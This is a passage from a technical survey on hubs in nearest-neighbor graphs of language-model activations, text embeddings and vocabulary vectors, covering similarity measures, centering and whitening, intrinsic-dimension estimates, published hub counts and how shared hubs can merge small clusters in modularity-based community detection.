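Cosine's denominator is the same for every pair, so uncentered cosine ranks neighbors almost exactly as Euclidean distance does, except that it ignores one direction out of thousands. Cosine produces no hubs in normally distributed data centered at the origin, but this no longer holds when the data has a large offset.

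Even a moderate offset removes much of it. If standard normal data has an offset and *m* is the average cosine between random pairs, then in high dimensions a candidate's rank in a query's list depends on the sum of two nearly independent terms. The first depends on both the query and the candidate. The second depends only on how closely the candidate points in the average direction, and its variance is *m* − *m*²/2 times that of the first. A candidate with a high second term has an advantage with every query, which makes it a hub. The table repeats the previous section's arithmetic for 10,000 points and *k* = 10.

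| Average cosine | Expected *N*₁₀ of a typical point | Expected *N*₁₀ of a point two standard deviations closer to the average direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.9 | 61 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 82 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 88 |
| Close to 1 | 0.8 | 89 |

The last row matches the earlier result for Euclidean distance. An average cosine of only 0.2 produces strong hubs. Activations are not normally distributed, so these counts are not predictions for Llama or Pythia, but they suggest that hubs can form even when the average cosine is low.

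Holmström and colleagues tested how much centering changes a score, from 0 to 1, for how thoroughly languages mix among each token's five nearest neighbors by cosine. Centering changed a model's highest score by only 0.003 on average. When they first averaged the activations over each sentence, the highest score changed by 0.043 on average and by up to 0.127. A larger change is expected, since averaging cancels much of what differs between tokens and leaves the offset intact. But the score depends only on the neighbors' languages, so it could stay the same even if most of the neighbors changed or a few points came to appear in many neighbor lists.

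### When one coordinate decides the cosine

A coordinate that varies a great deal causes a different problem, because it can outweigh the others in deciding which vectors count as neighbors. The vectors (100, 3, −4) and (100, −3, 4) are opposites in their last two coordinates, yet their cosine is 0.995 because they share the first. The vectors (100, 3, −4) and (−100, 3, −4) have the same last two coordinates, but their cosine is −0.995 because their first coordinates have opposite signs. Euclidean distance has the same problem, since the first pair is 10 apart and the second is 200 apart.

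Centering would remove the large coordinate if it had the same value in every vector, but centering does not help when the coordinate varies from one vector to the next.

Timkey and van Schijndel checked how much real similarities depend on such coordinates by deleting the top few and recomputing every cosine. After they deleted a single coordinate in BERT's second-to-last layer, the new cosines explained under 5% of the variance in the old ones. In GPT-2's final layer, the figure was 82% after one deletion and 23% after three. Deletion made little difference in early layers. Other coordinates mattered more for predicting text than the ones that dominate the cosine. Setting the dominant ones to zero in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet barely changed the models' predictions. Grouping these activations by cosine would therefore sort them largely by coordinates that the model hardly uses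 at that point.

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) is the most thorough recent study of the practical harm. It compares 19 similarity measures on 19 encoders, which are models that turn a sentence into a single vector. They range from small sentence encoders to language models with seven billion parameters, such as Qwen2.5-7B. The seven datasets contain pairs of sentences labeled for how similar their meanings are, whether one paraphrases the other, or whether one implies the other. For each combination of measure, encoder and dataset, Parupudi computed the Spearman correlation between the similarity scores and the labels. This correlation depends only on the order of the scores.

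In nine of the 19 encoders, a single coordinate held more than 1% of the variance, and the best alternative to cosine outperformed it by 0.055 on average. In the other ten, where the variance was spread more evenly, the gain was 0.001.

| Similarity measure | Gain over cosine, ten even encoders | Gain over cosine, nine uneven encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of the coordinates | 0.000 | +0.053 |
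| Canberra | −0.004 | +0.051 |
| Bray-Curtis | −0.001 | +0.039 |
| Manhattan | −0.001 | +0.028 |
| Euclidean | 0.000 | −0.006 |
| Chebyshev | −0.042 | −0.115 |
| Dot product | −0.019 | −0.152 |

The order of the measures fits the explanation. Rank correlation replaces each number with its rank within the vector, so a huge coordinate counts only as the largest. Manhattan distance adds up absolute differences instead of squared ones, so large differences count for less. Canberra and Bray-Curtis also add absolute differences, but divide them by the size of the numbers. Chebyshev distance uses only the single largest difference and does badly. The gain from rank correlation is modest in absolute terms, but cosine scored only 0.324 on the uneven encoders, compared with 0.602 on the even ones.

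Parupudi ruled out several other explanations. Encoders of the same size fell into different groups, the split appeared in every type of task, and scaling all vectors to length one made almost no difference. The share of variance in the top coordinate best predicted the gain, with a rank correlation of 0.86 across the encoders. GPT-2 was the extreme case, at 41%. The relationship also held among the nine uneven encoders alone, so it does not depend on where Parupudi divided the groups.

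The average cosine between random pairs predicted the gain less well. The encoder E5-large has an average cosine of 0.70, but its top coordinate holds only 0.2% of the variance, and it is in the group where cosine was hard to improve on. This agrees with the derivation above, because an offset makes cosine behave like Euclidean distance, which can still rank pairs well, while a dominant coordinate leaves the other coordinates with little influence on the cosine.

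To test the cause, Parupudi removed the top principal components, the directions with the most variance. On the uneven encoders, removing one component cut the alternatives' advantage over cosine by 38%, and removing ten cut it by 87%. Cosine's score rose from 0.324 to 0.417. Removing ten random directions cut the advantage by only 10%, so the effect comes from the dominant directions rather than from having fewer dimensions.

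Parupudi's results concern whole-sentence vectors and the ranking of labeled pairs. They show that dominant directions make cosine a worse measure of similarity in meaning, but not that these directions create hubs, because the study didn't count k-occurrences. A measure that ranks pairs better could still put a few points in far too many neighbor lists.

### Intrinsic dimension by layer

Radovanović and colleagues found that hubs depend more on intrinsic dimension than on the number of coordinates, so researchers would like to know the intrinsic dimension of activations. The common estimators use ratios of neighbor distances. The simplest takes the distances *r*₁ and *r*₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbors and computes

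$$\hat{d}=\frac{1}{\text{average of }\ln(r_2/r_1)}$$

In many dimensions, a point's first and second nearest neighbors are almost equally far away, so the logarithm of the ratio of their distances is small and the estimated dimension is high. If the second neighbor is typically 5% farther away than the first, the estimate is about 20.

Estimates for language models are usually near that value. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peaks of about 19 to 22 in six models whose activations have 768 to 2,048 coordinates. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports estimates of 5 to 38 for models with up to 4,096 coordinates. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) finds that the estimate peaks in the middle layers of every model it covers, including versions of Llama, Gemma and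 Qwen, and peaks again near the end in some.

Taken at face value, these numbers suggest moderate hubs, since random data with 20 dimensions had a skewness of 1.5 to 2.1 in the simulations described earlier. Hubs would also tend to be strongest in the middle layers, where researchers often look for abstract features.

Schulte and Rügamer give strong reasons not to take these estimates of intrinsic dimension literally. The estimators give values that are far too low when the true dimension is high. The estimates also contradict theory. A neural network's layers can stretch distances only by a limited factor, and such a mapping cannot raise the intrinsic dimension, yet the estimates rise through the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. Strictly speaking, the true dimension of a language model's activations is zero, because a finite vocabulary can produce only a countable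 set of points.

Schulte and Rügamer find that the estimates instead follow how widely the variance is spread over directions. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbors grow by similar amounts, so their ratios shrink toward 1 and the estimates rise. The estimates are still useful for studying hubs, because hubs form when a query's candidate neighbors are at nearly equal distances, and the ratios measure how close to equal those distances are, whatever the true dimension is. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026) estimates the dimension of Qwen3-8B's activations at six neighborhood sizes, from 16 to 512 points, and the smallest is the most relevant to a graph with *k* = 15. Even at that size, the estimate cannot replace counting neighbors, as the movie reviews in the previous section showed.

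### Repairs to the vectors

Researchers can spread activations more evenly before comparing them, or leave the vectors unchanged and rescale the distances.

| Repair | What it does | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Centering | Subtracts the mean vector | Leaves rogue dimensions with their high variance |
| Standardizing | Centers, then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation | Misses dominant directions that are spread over many coordinates |
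| Removing top components | Centers, then deletes the directions with the most variance | Depends on how many directions are deleted |
| Whitening | Centers, then rotates and rescales so that all directions have equal variance and no correlation | Magnifies directions that may contain only noise |

Timkey and van Schijndel compared the first three by how well the resulting cosines matched human judgments of word similarity. Standardizing worked best and helped in nearly every layer. Centering alone helped in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates still determined most of the variation in cosine. The effect of removing components depended heavily on how many were removed. In RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, removing one component worked better than removing seven, the number given by the usual rule.

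Centering has no effect on Euclidean neighbors, but it can restore some of cosine's protection against hubs. Massive activations can prevent this by distorting the mean. In the earlier example, where 1 token in 30 has a vector 100 times as long as the others, the mean vector is more than three times as long as an ordinary activation. If the ordinary activations had no shared offset, subtracting this mean would give them one, and the average cosine between them would be about 0.92. Dropping the first tokens, and any others with extreme values, before computing the mean is therefore safer.

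Clusters also limit how much centering helps. After the overall mean is subtracted, the members of a cluster still share the offset from that mean to the cluster's own center, so cosine may again behave like Euclidean distance within the cluster.

Whitening could make hubs worse. If activations were normally distributed, whitening would give them the standard normal distribution from the previous section, where Euclidean distance produces strong hubs and cosine produces almost none. This is a reason to use cosine after whitening, although real activations may not follow this pattern.

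### What the dominant directions contain

The main risk of these repairs is that a dominant direction may carry information. In Parupudi's study, removing ten components from the even encoders lowered cosine's score by 0.014, presumably because the components held some of the meaning.

Most features of a sparse autoencoder fire on few tokens, but some are dense, here meaning that they fire on more than 10% of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found that the directions of dense features in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, belong to the residual stream itself. Many researchers had suspected that dense features were accidents of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues deleted the dense features' directions from the activations and trained a new autoencoder on what remained, and it learned almost no dense features. When they instead deleted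 the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, the new autoencoder did learn dense features.

Some of these directions clearly track the part of speech, the first letter of the next word, or the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text. One pair tracks the model's uncertainty about its next token, and deleting a direction from that pair changed the uncertainty. Others seem to track the current topic of a passage. When the researchers strengthened one of these, the model's continuation often shifted to the matching topic from the same passage.

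This evidence against removing top components is weaker than it first appears. One pair of dense features, whose meaning is unclear, reconstructs most of the first principal component. The other dense features lie mostly outside the top five, so removing a few top components would leave most of the known dense directions in place. Standardizing and whitening could affect more of these directions because they reduce the weight of every high-variance direction. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense features and suspect that some are only noisy mixtures of sparse ones.

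Keeping only the top components is risky for the opposite reason, since the remaining directions can hold information an investigator needs. Holmström and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify a text's language from its activations. In the middle layers of models such as Qwen3-8B, the components that held 98% of the variance gave accuracy no better than chance, while the remaining directions gave 96% to 99%. Reducing those activations to their main components would have discarded even the language of the text. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's limit of 200 components is much less severe than two, but it also selects directions by variance, and a rare feature contributes little variance.

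Whether to keep a dominant direction also depends on what the investigator is looking for. A token's position in its sentence is real information, but it gets in the way of a search for signs of deception, while the model's uncertainty might be relevant. Before removing a direction, an investigator can check whether it tracks position, punctuation, part of speech or uncertainty, all of which are easy to compute for every token.

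## Have hubs been measured in language models?

Researchers have found that hubs are common among the last-layer vectors and vocabulary vectors of several open language models, and among the text embeddings that search systems use. There appear to be no published hub counts for middle-layer activations, where researchers usually look for features.

The main evidence comes from Nielsen and colleagues, who studied OPT-6.7B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They took 50,000 passages of 20 words from each of three corpora: Bookcorpus (books), WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles) and Pile10k (a sample of the large mixed collection used to train Pythia). The passages begin and end at random points, often mid-sentence. They represented each passage, or context, by its last token's vector at the last layer. As before, *k* is 10 and a hub is a point with *N*₁₀ of at least 100.

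### Contexts and the tokens that follow them

To study the comparison that a model itself makes between a context and the vocabulary, Nielsen and colleagues convert its next-token probabilities into a distance,

$$d(x,y) = 1 - p(y \mid x)$$

where *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability of token *y* after context *x*. A context's ten nearest neighbors are then the ten likeliest next tokens.

They prove that these distances do not concentrate as the dimension grows, unless the predictions approach a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely. The proof relies on Durrant and Kabán's result that concentration requires the relative variance of the distances to go to zero. The probabilities after any context add up to 1, so with *v* tokens the mean distance is always 1 − 1/*v*. The variance is

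$$\mathrm{Var}(d) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{v}\sum_{j=1}^{v}\left(p(y_j \mid x)-\frac{1}{v}\right)^2\right]$$

This can go to zero only if all the probabilities approach 1/*v*. The five models' predictions are far from uniform, with averages between 0.35 and 0.45 on a scale where 0 is a uniform prediction and about 1 is complete certainty.

The theorem's guarantee is limited because it keeps the vocabulary size fixed. With 50,000 tokens, even a model that was certain of every next token would have a relative variance of only 0.00002, because nearly all tokens would be at a distance of 1. Neighbor lists depend on a few likely tokens being much closer than the rest, and the measured distances do reach almost to zero. The theorem rules out concentration as the cause of hubs, but it doesn't rule out hubs.

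All five models have very strong hubs here. The skewness of *N*₁₀ ranges from 41 to 90. In every model and corpus, at least one token is among the ten most likely after more than 10,000 of the 50,000 contexts. On Pile10k, Pythia has 540 hubs, which appear in an average of 598 top-ten lists each. These hubs are about 1% of its vocabulary but fill about 65% of the places in the lists.

The largest of these hubs are line breaks, commas and words such as *the* and *and*. These tokens can follow many contexts, so the hubs are not nuisance hubs. Across the models and corpora, the hubs' counts have a rank correlation of 0.63 to 0.79 with the tokens' frequency in the corpus that supplied the contexts.

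The hubs also depend on the kind of text. Pythia's hub counts on Pile10k correlate at 0.71 with token frequencies in Pile10k, but only at 0.25 with frequencies in Bookcorpus. Part of this drop is probably due to formatting, because Bookcorpus is all lower case and a common token such as *The* never appears there. But hub counts on Bookcorpus also correlate more strongly with Bookcorpus frequencies (0.72) than with Pile10k frequencies (0.60), and formatting is less likely to explain that difference.

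When Pythia's top prediction on Pile10k is a hub, it is correct 39% of the time, compared with 28% for other tokens. Hub predictions are correct more often in every model and corpus, by 5 to 11 percentage points. This may be because frequent tokens are easier to predict, so the difference doesn't prove that hubs improve predictions, but it suggests they are harmless. Nielsen and colleagues describe hubs as the result of a sensible guessing strategy and advise against removing them.

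Copies of Pythia saved at different stages of training show how this strategy develops. Prediction hubs are already present after 512 of the 143,000 training steps, with a skewness of 61 on Pile10k. At that point, the hubs' counts on Bookcorpus have a correlation of only 0.39 with token frequency there. The correlation rises to 0.62 by step 4,000 and 0.72 by the end of training.

### Contexts compared with one another

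Nielsen and colleagues also found hubs when they compared contexts with one another, as researchers do when they group activations. The table gives their results for Pile10k with Euclidean distance. The share of places is the number of hubs times their average count, divided by the 500,000 places in all the lists.

| Model | Hubs | Skewness | Largest *N*₁₀ | Places filled by hubs | Hubs after scaling vectors to length one |
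|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 404 | 12.4 | 887 | 15% | 156 |
| Mistral | 292 | 43.3 | 2,723 | 12% | 201 |
| OPT | 181 | 11.0 | 700 | 6% | 180 |
| Llama | 85 | 4.1 | 279 | 2% | 34 |
| OLMo | 41 | 3.6 | 220 | 1% | 41 |

If every context were equally likely to appear in a list, a count of 100 would practically never occur, so all five models have real hubs. The models differ a great deal, although they are similar in size and processed the same texts. In Pythia's neighbor graph, about one link in seven leads to a hub, compared with one in a hundred in OLMo's. Even Pythia's hubs are much less dominant than those in the earlier example with random normal data, where about 2% of the points filled nearly half of the places in the neighbor lists.

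Scaling all vectors to length one, which gives the same neighbors as cosine similarity, removes more than half of the hubs in Pythia and Llama, so differences in length must contribute to them. Scaling has almost no effect on the hubs in OLMo and OPT, probably because their last-layer vectors already have nearly equal lengths. Language models can therefore still have hubs under cosine similarity, as the previous section's arithmetic for vectors with a shared offset suggested.

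The skewness for Mistral after scaling looks wrong. It is 70.69 on all three corpora, although the number of hubs and the largest count differ between corpora. Skewness would be exactly 70.69 if the same ten of the 50,000 contexts filled every list, yet the largest count on Pile10k is only 596. The skewness and the counts cannot describe the same lists, so it is best to ignore the skewness figure.

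The model's own way of comparing vectors avoids concentration. Nielsen and colleagues also tried it between contexts, taking dot products and converting them to probabilities. In OPT and Llama, nine contexts then appeared in nearly all 50,000 lists. The cause is probably numerical. Almost all of each context's probability falls on itself, which leaves the others tied at zero, and the software may break the tie the same way every time.

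### Do these hubs resemble their neighbors?

Nielsen and colleagues conclude that the hubs among contexts are nuisance hubs, because they appear in the nearest-neighbor lists of unrelated texts. One of Pythia's top hubs ends partway through a citation about bin packing, a mathematical problem. It is among the ten nearest neighbors of a passage about a former communication student in Brazil and another about an eviction. One of OLMo's top hubs, a vague remark that almost no one does something for long, is a neighbor of a passage about an aviation podcast.

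This evidence is suggestive but limited to a few examples for each model, judged by reading them. The last layer's vector also determines the next token, so two passages on unrelated topics could be close because similar words are likely to follow them. A reader looking for a shared topic would miss this real similarity. A stronger test would check whether hubs and their neighbors lead to similar predictions more often than random pairs do.

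Some hubs may reflect the data more than the model. Several of the top hubs in OPT and Mistral are garbled sentences that read like machine-written spam. An investigator could find such hubs by reading the points that appear most often as nearest neighbors before grouping any.

The history of Pythia's training gives some information about where context hubs come from. These results are again for Pile10k with Euclidean distance.

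| Training step | Hubs | Skewness | Largest *N*₁₀ | Hubs after scaling vectors to length one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0 | 1.5 | below 100 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 77 | 4.5 | 290 | 71 |
| 16,000 | 324 | 15.0 | 1,167 | 183 |
| 64,000 | 484 | 45.4 | 4,113 | 152 |
| 143,000 (final) | 404 | 12.4 | 887 | 156 |

The vectors have the same number of coordinates at every step, so that number alone cannot explain the hubs. This fits the earlier finding that hubs depend on how the data vary, not on how many coordinates the vectors have. The largest count falls by more than three quarters between step 64,000 and the end, so hubness does not grow steadily. After scaling, the number of hubs changes little from step 16,000 onward, which suggests that the later swings come mostly from the vectors' lengths. Only Pythia has been tracked in this way, so other models may develop differently.

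### Vocabulary vectors compared with one another

The strongest nuisance hubs appeared when Nielsen and colleagues compared each model's vocabulary vectors (the rows of its unembedding matrix) with one another.

| Model | Hubs, Euclidean | Largest *N*₁₀, Euclidean | Hubs, length one | Largest *N*₁₀, length one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 219 | 7,010 | 213 | 480 |
| OLMo | 182 | 16,758 | 2 | 153 |
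| OPT | 121 | 49,567 | 131 | 17,868 |
| Mistral | 92 | 15,492 | 42 | 5,908 |
| Llama | 154 | 75,630 | 157 | 9,633 |

In OPT, a single token is among the ten nearest neighbors of nearly all of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. In Llama, the largest hub appears in the ten-nearest-neighbor lists of more than half of the 128,000 tokens.

Most of these hubs are junk tokens. In OPT they include padding and masking tokens and an invented placeholder word. In Pythia they are long runs of spaces with line breaks, and in Llama they are mostly odd combinations of code punctuation and line breaks. OLMo is a partial exception, because its top hubs are fragments of real words, such as *supernat*. Unlike the counts for the prediction hubs, the counts for these hubs have almost no positive correlation with token frequency. With Euclidean distance, the correlations range from −0.45 to 0.05. Many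 of the hubs never occur in the corpora.

The vocabulary results also complicate the explanation of nuisance hubs. Nielsen and colleagues tested for concentration by checking for a gap between zero and the smallest distances. They found one in Pythia and OPT but not in OLMo, Mistral or Llama, which still have strong hubs. A gap above zero is a looser criterion than a vanishing relative variance, so these results don't refute the theory. But they do mean that investigators can't rule out hubs from a histogram of distances.

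Rare tokens may become hubs because training seldom moves their vectors, which could leave them close together or close to the mean. Nielsen and colleagues do not test this and leave the cause to future work. The largest counts drop after scaling, which suggests that vector length is part of the explanation.

Newer models have similar hubs. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) examined six models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. It used the input embeddings, the vectors a model starts from when it processes each token, and linked two tokens if their cosine similarity exceeded a threshold. In all six models, at least 99 of the 100 tokens with the most links contain no letter or digit. They are closing brackets, semicolons and quotation marks joined to line breaks. Three of the six models are distilled and inherit most of their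 vocabulary vectors from an earlier model, so they add little independent evidence.

These link counts are not k-occurrences, because the graph uses a threshold, but they are still informative. Hu also built graphs from random normal vectors with the same mean and covariance as each model's embeddings, and these graphs had a similar tail of highly connected points. The mean and covariance are therefore enough to produce such hubs, without any meaningful relation between the tokens.

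Geometry doesn't explain everything in Hu's graphs, though. With the same number of links, the largest connected group held 2% to 13% of the tokens in the real models, but 17% to 55% in the random data. Between 26% and 42% of the real links joined tokens that differ only in capitalization or surrounding spaces. So a graph can contain many accurate local links even if it has nuisance hubs.

Hu also provides a direct check on whether a model uses this kind of graph. Rotating each of Qwen3-8B's input vectors slightly, to a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the original, removed 92% of the links. A random rotation of the same size removed only 9%. On two prompts, the model's text was just as fluent and varied after the first rotation as after the second. This supports Nielsen and colleagues' distinction between comparisons that a model makes and comparisons that only researchers make. It also means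 a striking neighbor graph is not, by itself, evidence of how the model works.

### Text embeddings

A text embedding is a single vector that represents a whole text, produced by a model trained to place similar texts close together. Researchers have counted neighbors in embeddings more often than in activations, because search systems depend on embeddings.

*Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (Nielsen and Hansen, 2023) tested four widely available embedding models on three collections of text. The skewness of *N*₁₀ was between 6.6 and 11.5 on 20 Newsgroups, which contains posts to online discussion groups, but only about 2 on news articles and on questions from Yahoo Answers. So the same model can have strong hubs on one dataset and weak ones on another. All four models had seen Yahoo Answers during training, which Nielsen and Hansen think may have reduced hubness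 there. They attribute the low values for the news articles to the nature of that dataset.

The high values for 20 Newsgroups may simply come from blank posts. The collection has 268 posts that are empty or contain only whitespace. Nielsen and Hansen found that ten of these had counts above 100, while 252 had a count of zero. This would happen if the blank posts had identical vectors and the software always chose the same ten as the nearest neighbors of the rest.

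A second measure, the Robin Hood score, is the fraction of places in the neighbor lists that would have to be reassigned for every point to have the same count. One of Nielsen and Hansen's models had a skewness of 8.79 and a score of 0.35 on this dataset. Random normal data in their simulations reached the same score with a skewness of only 2.32. This also suggests that the model's high skewness comes largely from a few extreme points, not from very unequal counts throughout the data.

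Duplicates could cause the same problem with activations. In most current language models, a token's activation cannot depend on later tokens. If many texts begin with the same token, their first activations will be identical, and a sample that pools all positions will contain many copies of one vector. Removing duplicates before counting neighbors avoids mistaking their effect for a property of the model.

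In *HypRAG*, Madhu, Bui and colleagues (2026) measured hubs in a search task, where each query's neighbors are text passages. They used 6,980 queries and 100,000 passages from MS MARCO, a standard search benchmark, and retrieved ten passages per query. Their models have 149 million parameters, far fewer than the language models above. Two of their three systems use hyperbolic space, a curved space in which volume grows exponentially with distance from the center.

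| System | Vector used for a passage | Skewness | Passages never retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | One special token | 141.4 | 97% |
| Euclidean | Average over tokens | 71.3 | 74% |
| Hyperbolic | Weighted average designed to keep passages apart | 17.0 | 62% |

Hubs explain only the part of each figure in the last column that exceeds about 50%. The queries' results have only 69,800 places for 100,000 passages, so about 50% of the passages would go unretrieved even if every passage were equally likely to fill each place. The excess is still large for the first system, and the skewness is far above the value of about 1.2 that equal chances would give.

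The difference between the two hyperbolic systems is the most relevant result for work on activations. Changing how token vectors are combined into one vector per passage lowered the skewness from 141 to 17. Researchers who group activations make a similar choice when they either use the last token or average over the text. The effect in ordinary language models could be smaller or go the other way, but a hub count measured with one method need not hold for another.

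### Middle layers, feature directions and frontier models

Nobody appears to have published k-occurrence counts for middle-layer activations, sparse-autoencoder feature directions, or frontier models. The closest work on layers may be research cited by Hu that traced hub tokens and the neighbors grouped around them from one layer to the next. Holmström and colleagues built neighbor lists in middle layers for their study of languages, and counting how often each token appears in such lists would take little extra work.

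The results for the last layer may not hold for the middle layers. *Layer by Layer* (2025) reports a marked dip in the entropy of representations at intermediate layers, which means that they vary in fewer directions there. The dip appears mainly where a layer's output is added to the residual stream, which is where researchers usually search for features. Fewer directions would suggest weaker hubs, but estimates of intrinsic dimension based on neighbor distances peak in the middle layers, which would suggest stronger ones. Neither measure identifies which activations would become hubs.

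It is even harder to predict whether hubs occur among feature directions. Like a vocabulary vector, each direction stands for one item in a fixed list, and some items are very rare. If rarely used tokens become hubs because training leaves their vectors undeveloped, the directions of features that seldom fire might become hubs for the same reason. But sparse autoencoders learn their directions differently, often holding them all to the same length, and giving OLMo's vocabulary vectors the same length removed all but two hubs.

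Frontier models are larger than the models in these studies, and outside researchers usually cannot read their activations. Size alone may be a poor guide to whether they have hubs, because on Pile10k, Pythia has about ten times as many context hubs as OLMo and more than three times the skewness, although the two models are nearly the same size. Developers with access could use the same count to check their own models for hubs.

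## How do hubs distort neighbor graphs and clusters?

Hubs can join groups of points that have little in common. The damage depends on the method used to build a graph from neighbor lists and the algorithm used to split it, and small groups are at much more risk than large ones. The evidence comes from arithmetic and from other kinds of data, such as gene measurements and newsgroup posts, so applying it to activations is an inference.

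### From neighbor lists to a graph

Community-detection algorithms usually ignore the direction of links, so an investigator first has to decide which links to keep. *Optimal construction of k-nearest neighbor graphs for identifying noisy clusters* (Maier, Hein and von Luxburg, 2009) defines the two common options. One links two points if either lists the other, and the other, called the mutual graph, links them only if each lists the other. A third option is to weight each link by the share of neighbors the two points have in common. The table shows what happens with *k* = 10 to a hub that appears in 500 lists and an antihub that appears in none.

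| Graph | Links of the hub | Links of the antihub |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every link | 500 to 510 | 10 |
| Mutual links only | At most 10 | 0 |
| Keep every link, weighted by shared neighbors | 500 to 510, many of them weak | 10, of varying weight |

In the six-point example from the first section, the mutual graph keeps only the link between A and B, so the other four points have no links.

The mutual graph limits every hub to *k* links, but it also isolates every antihub. In the earlier example with 10,000 random normal points, nearly half appeared in no neighbor list, so they would have no links. A clustering algorithm would put each of them in its own group.

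Even so, mutual links can protect a rare group. Suppose *k* = 15 and each of the 12 activations with an unusual intention from the first section lists the other 11 as neighbors. All 66 links among them remain. Their 48 links to other activations are removed unless those activations list them in return, and a hub is unlikely to do so because its own list has only 15 places. The protection weakens if five or more outside activations are closer to a member than the farthest other member is, because that farthest member then drops off the list.

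Maier and colleagues prove that the mutual graph is better when the goal is to find only the most distinct cluster. Its chance of success depends on that cluster alone, whereas in a graph that keeps every link it depends on the least distinct cluster. The two graphs differ little when the goal is to find all the clusters. The proofs assume a fixed dimension and a growing number of points. Hubs eventually disappear under those conditions, so the results are weak evidence about data with strong hubs. In *Using the Mutual k-Nearest Neighbor Graphs for Semi-supervised Classification of Natural Language* (2011), Ozaki, Shimbo and colleagues recommend mutual graphs for high-dimensional text data when only some of the texts have labels.

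Maier and colleagues also find that the best *k* for identifying a cluster grows in proportion to the number of points, much faster than earlier theory suggested. This suits clusters that make up a fixed share of the data, but it is a problem for finding rare features. If a group stays at 12 activations as the dataset grows, any *k* above 11 links each of them to points outside the group.

Weighting by shared neighbors works well against a single hub. The hub appears in 500 lists but has only ten neighbors of its own, so it shares few neighbors with most of the points that list it. The method is less reliable when several hubs appear together. If the same four hubs appear in the ten-place lists of every point in two unrelated groups, any two points from different groups share 40% of their neighbors, while two points from the same group share only about 44% if their other six neighbors are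 random members of that group.

Lower hubness doesn't guarantee better neighbors. In *Can Shared Nearest Neighbors Reduce Hubness in High-Dimensional Spaces?*, Flexer and Schnitzer (2013) replaced the distance between two points with the overlap between their lists of 50 nearest neighbors. Across six text and biology datasets, hubness, measured by the skewness of *N*₅, fell from between 4.2 and 16.5 to between 1.5 and 3.9. They then classified each point by a vote of its five nearest neighbors. Accuracy rose on three datasets and fell on the other three. It rose from 26.6% to 40.8% on Twitter posts, for example, but fell from 65.6% to 57.5% on newsgroup posts. One possible reason for the losses is that counting overlaps discards the distances themselves. On four of the datasets, the new measure took fewer than 20 different values.

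### When do shared hubs merge two groups?

Many community-detection programs, including common versions of Leiden, look for the grouping with the highest modularity. For a graph with *m* links,

$$Q = \sum_c \left[\frac{e_c}{m} - \gamma\left(\frac{d_c}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

Here *e*<sub>c</sub> is the number of links inside group *c*, and *d*<sub>c</sub> is the number of link ends in it (the sum of its members' link counts). The first term is the share of all links that fall inside the group. With γ = 1, the second term is the share expected if the link ends were paired at random. The resolution γ weights this expected share, so a lower γ gives fewer, larger groups.

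The second term partly protects modularity from hubs. A hub has many link ends, so the formula already includes a high expected number of links to it from all parts of the graph.

Suppose that two groups have 100 points each and every point has ten links, of which *h* go to four hubs that both groups share. To keep the sums simple, ignore the hubs' own lists and count every entry in the other points' lists as one link, for a total of 2,000. Put two of the hubs in each group. By symmetry, each group has half of the link ends, so the expected share is 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5. Half of the links to hubs cross from one group to the other, which is 0.05*h* of all links. The two possible groupings score

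$$Q_{\text{apart}} = 1 - 0.05h - 0.5\gamma, \qquad Q_{\text{merged}} = 1 - \gamma$$

Merging is better when 0.05*h* is greater than 0.5γ, that is, when the hubs' share of the links, *h*/10, is greater than γ. A list can contain each hub only once, so *h* is at most 4 here.

| Links to hubs per point | γ = 1: apart, merged | γ = 0.5: apart, merged | γ = 0.3: apart, merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0 | 0.75, 0.50 | 0.85, 0.70 |
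| 2 | 0.40, 0 | 0.65, 0.50 | 0.75, 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.30, 0 | 0.55, 0.50 | 0.65, 0.70 |

The groups merge only when the hubs' share of the links exceeds γ, which is impossible at γ = 1. Lower values of γ give coarser clusters, so fewer hubs are enough to merge the groups. At γ = 0.3, four hub links per point are enough. The threshold is the same for any number of equal groups that share the hubs evenly. In the last-layer lists that Nielsen and colleagues computed for Pythia, hubs filled about 15% of the places. With that share of hub links, the groups in a graph like this one would merge only at a γ below 0.15.

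This protection does not extend to small groups. In general, merging groups A and B raises modularity if the number of links between them exceeds

$$\frac{\gamma\, d_A\, d_B}{2m}$$

Suppose the 12 unusual activations are in a dataset of 10,000 activations with 15 links each, which makes 300,000 link ends. If none of the 12 is in an outside activation's neighbor list, they have 312 link ends, 180 from their own lists and 132 from appearing in one another's. A typical group of 500 activations has about 15,000. At γ = 1, the threshold for merging the two groups is 312 × 15,000 / 300,000, or 15.6 links. The 12 have 48 links to outside activations, so they merge with the larger group if at least 16 of those links go to hubs in it. In a dataset of 100,000 activations with groups of the same sizes, two links would be enough.

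Raising γ raises this threshold, but it also makes the algorithm more likely to split large groups that belong together. Collecting more activations helps only if they include more examples of the rare behavior.

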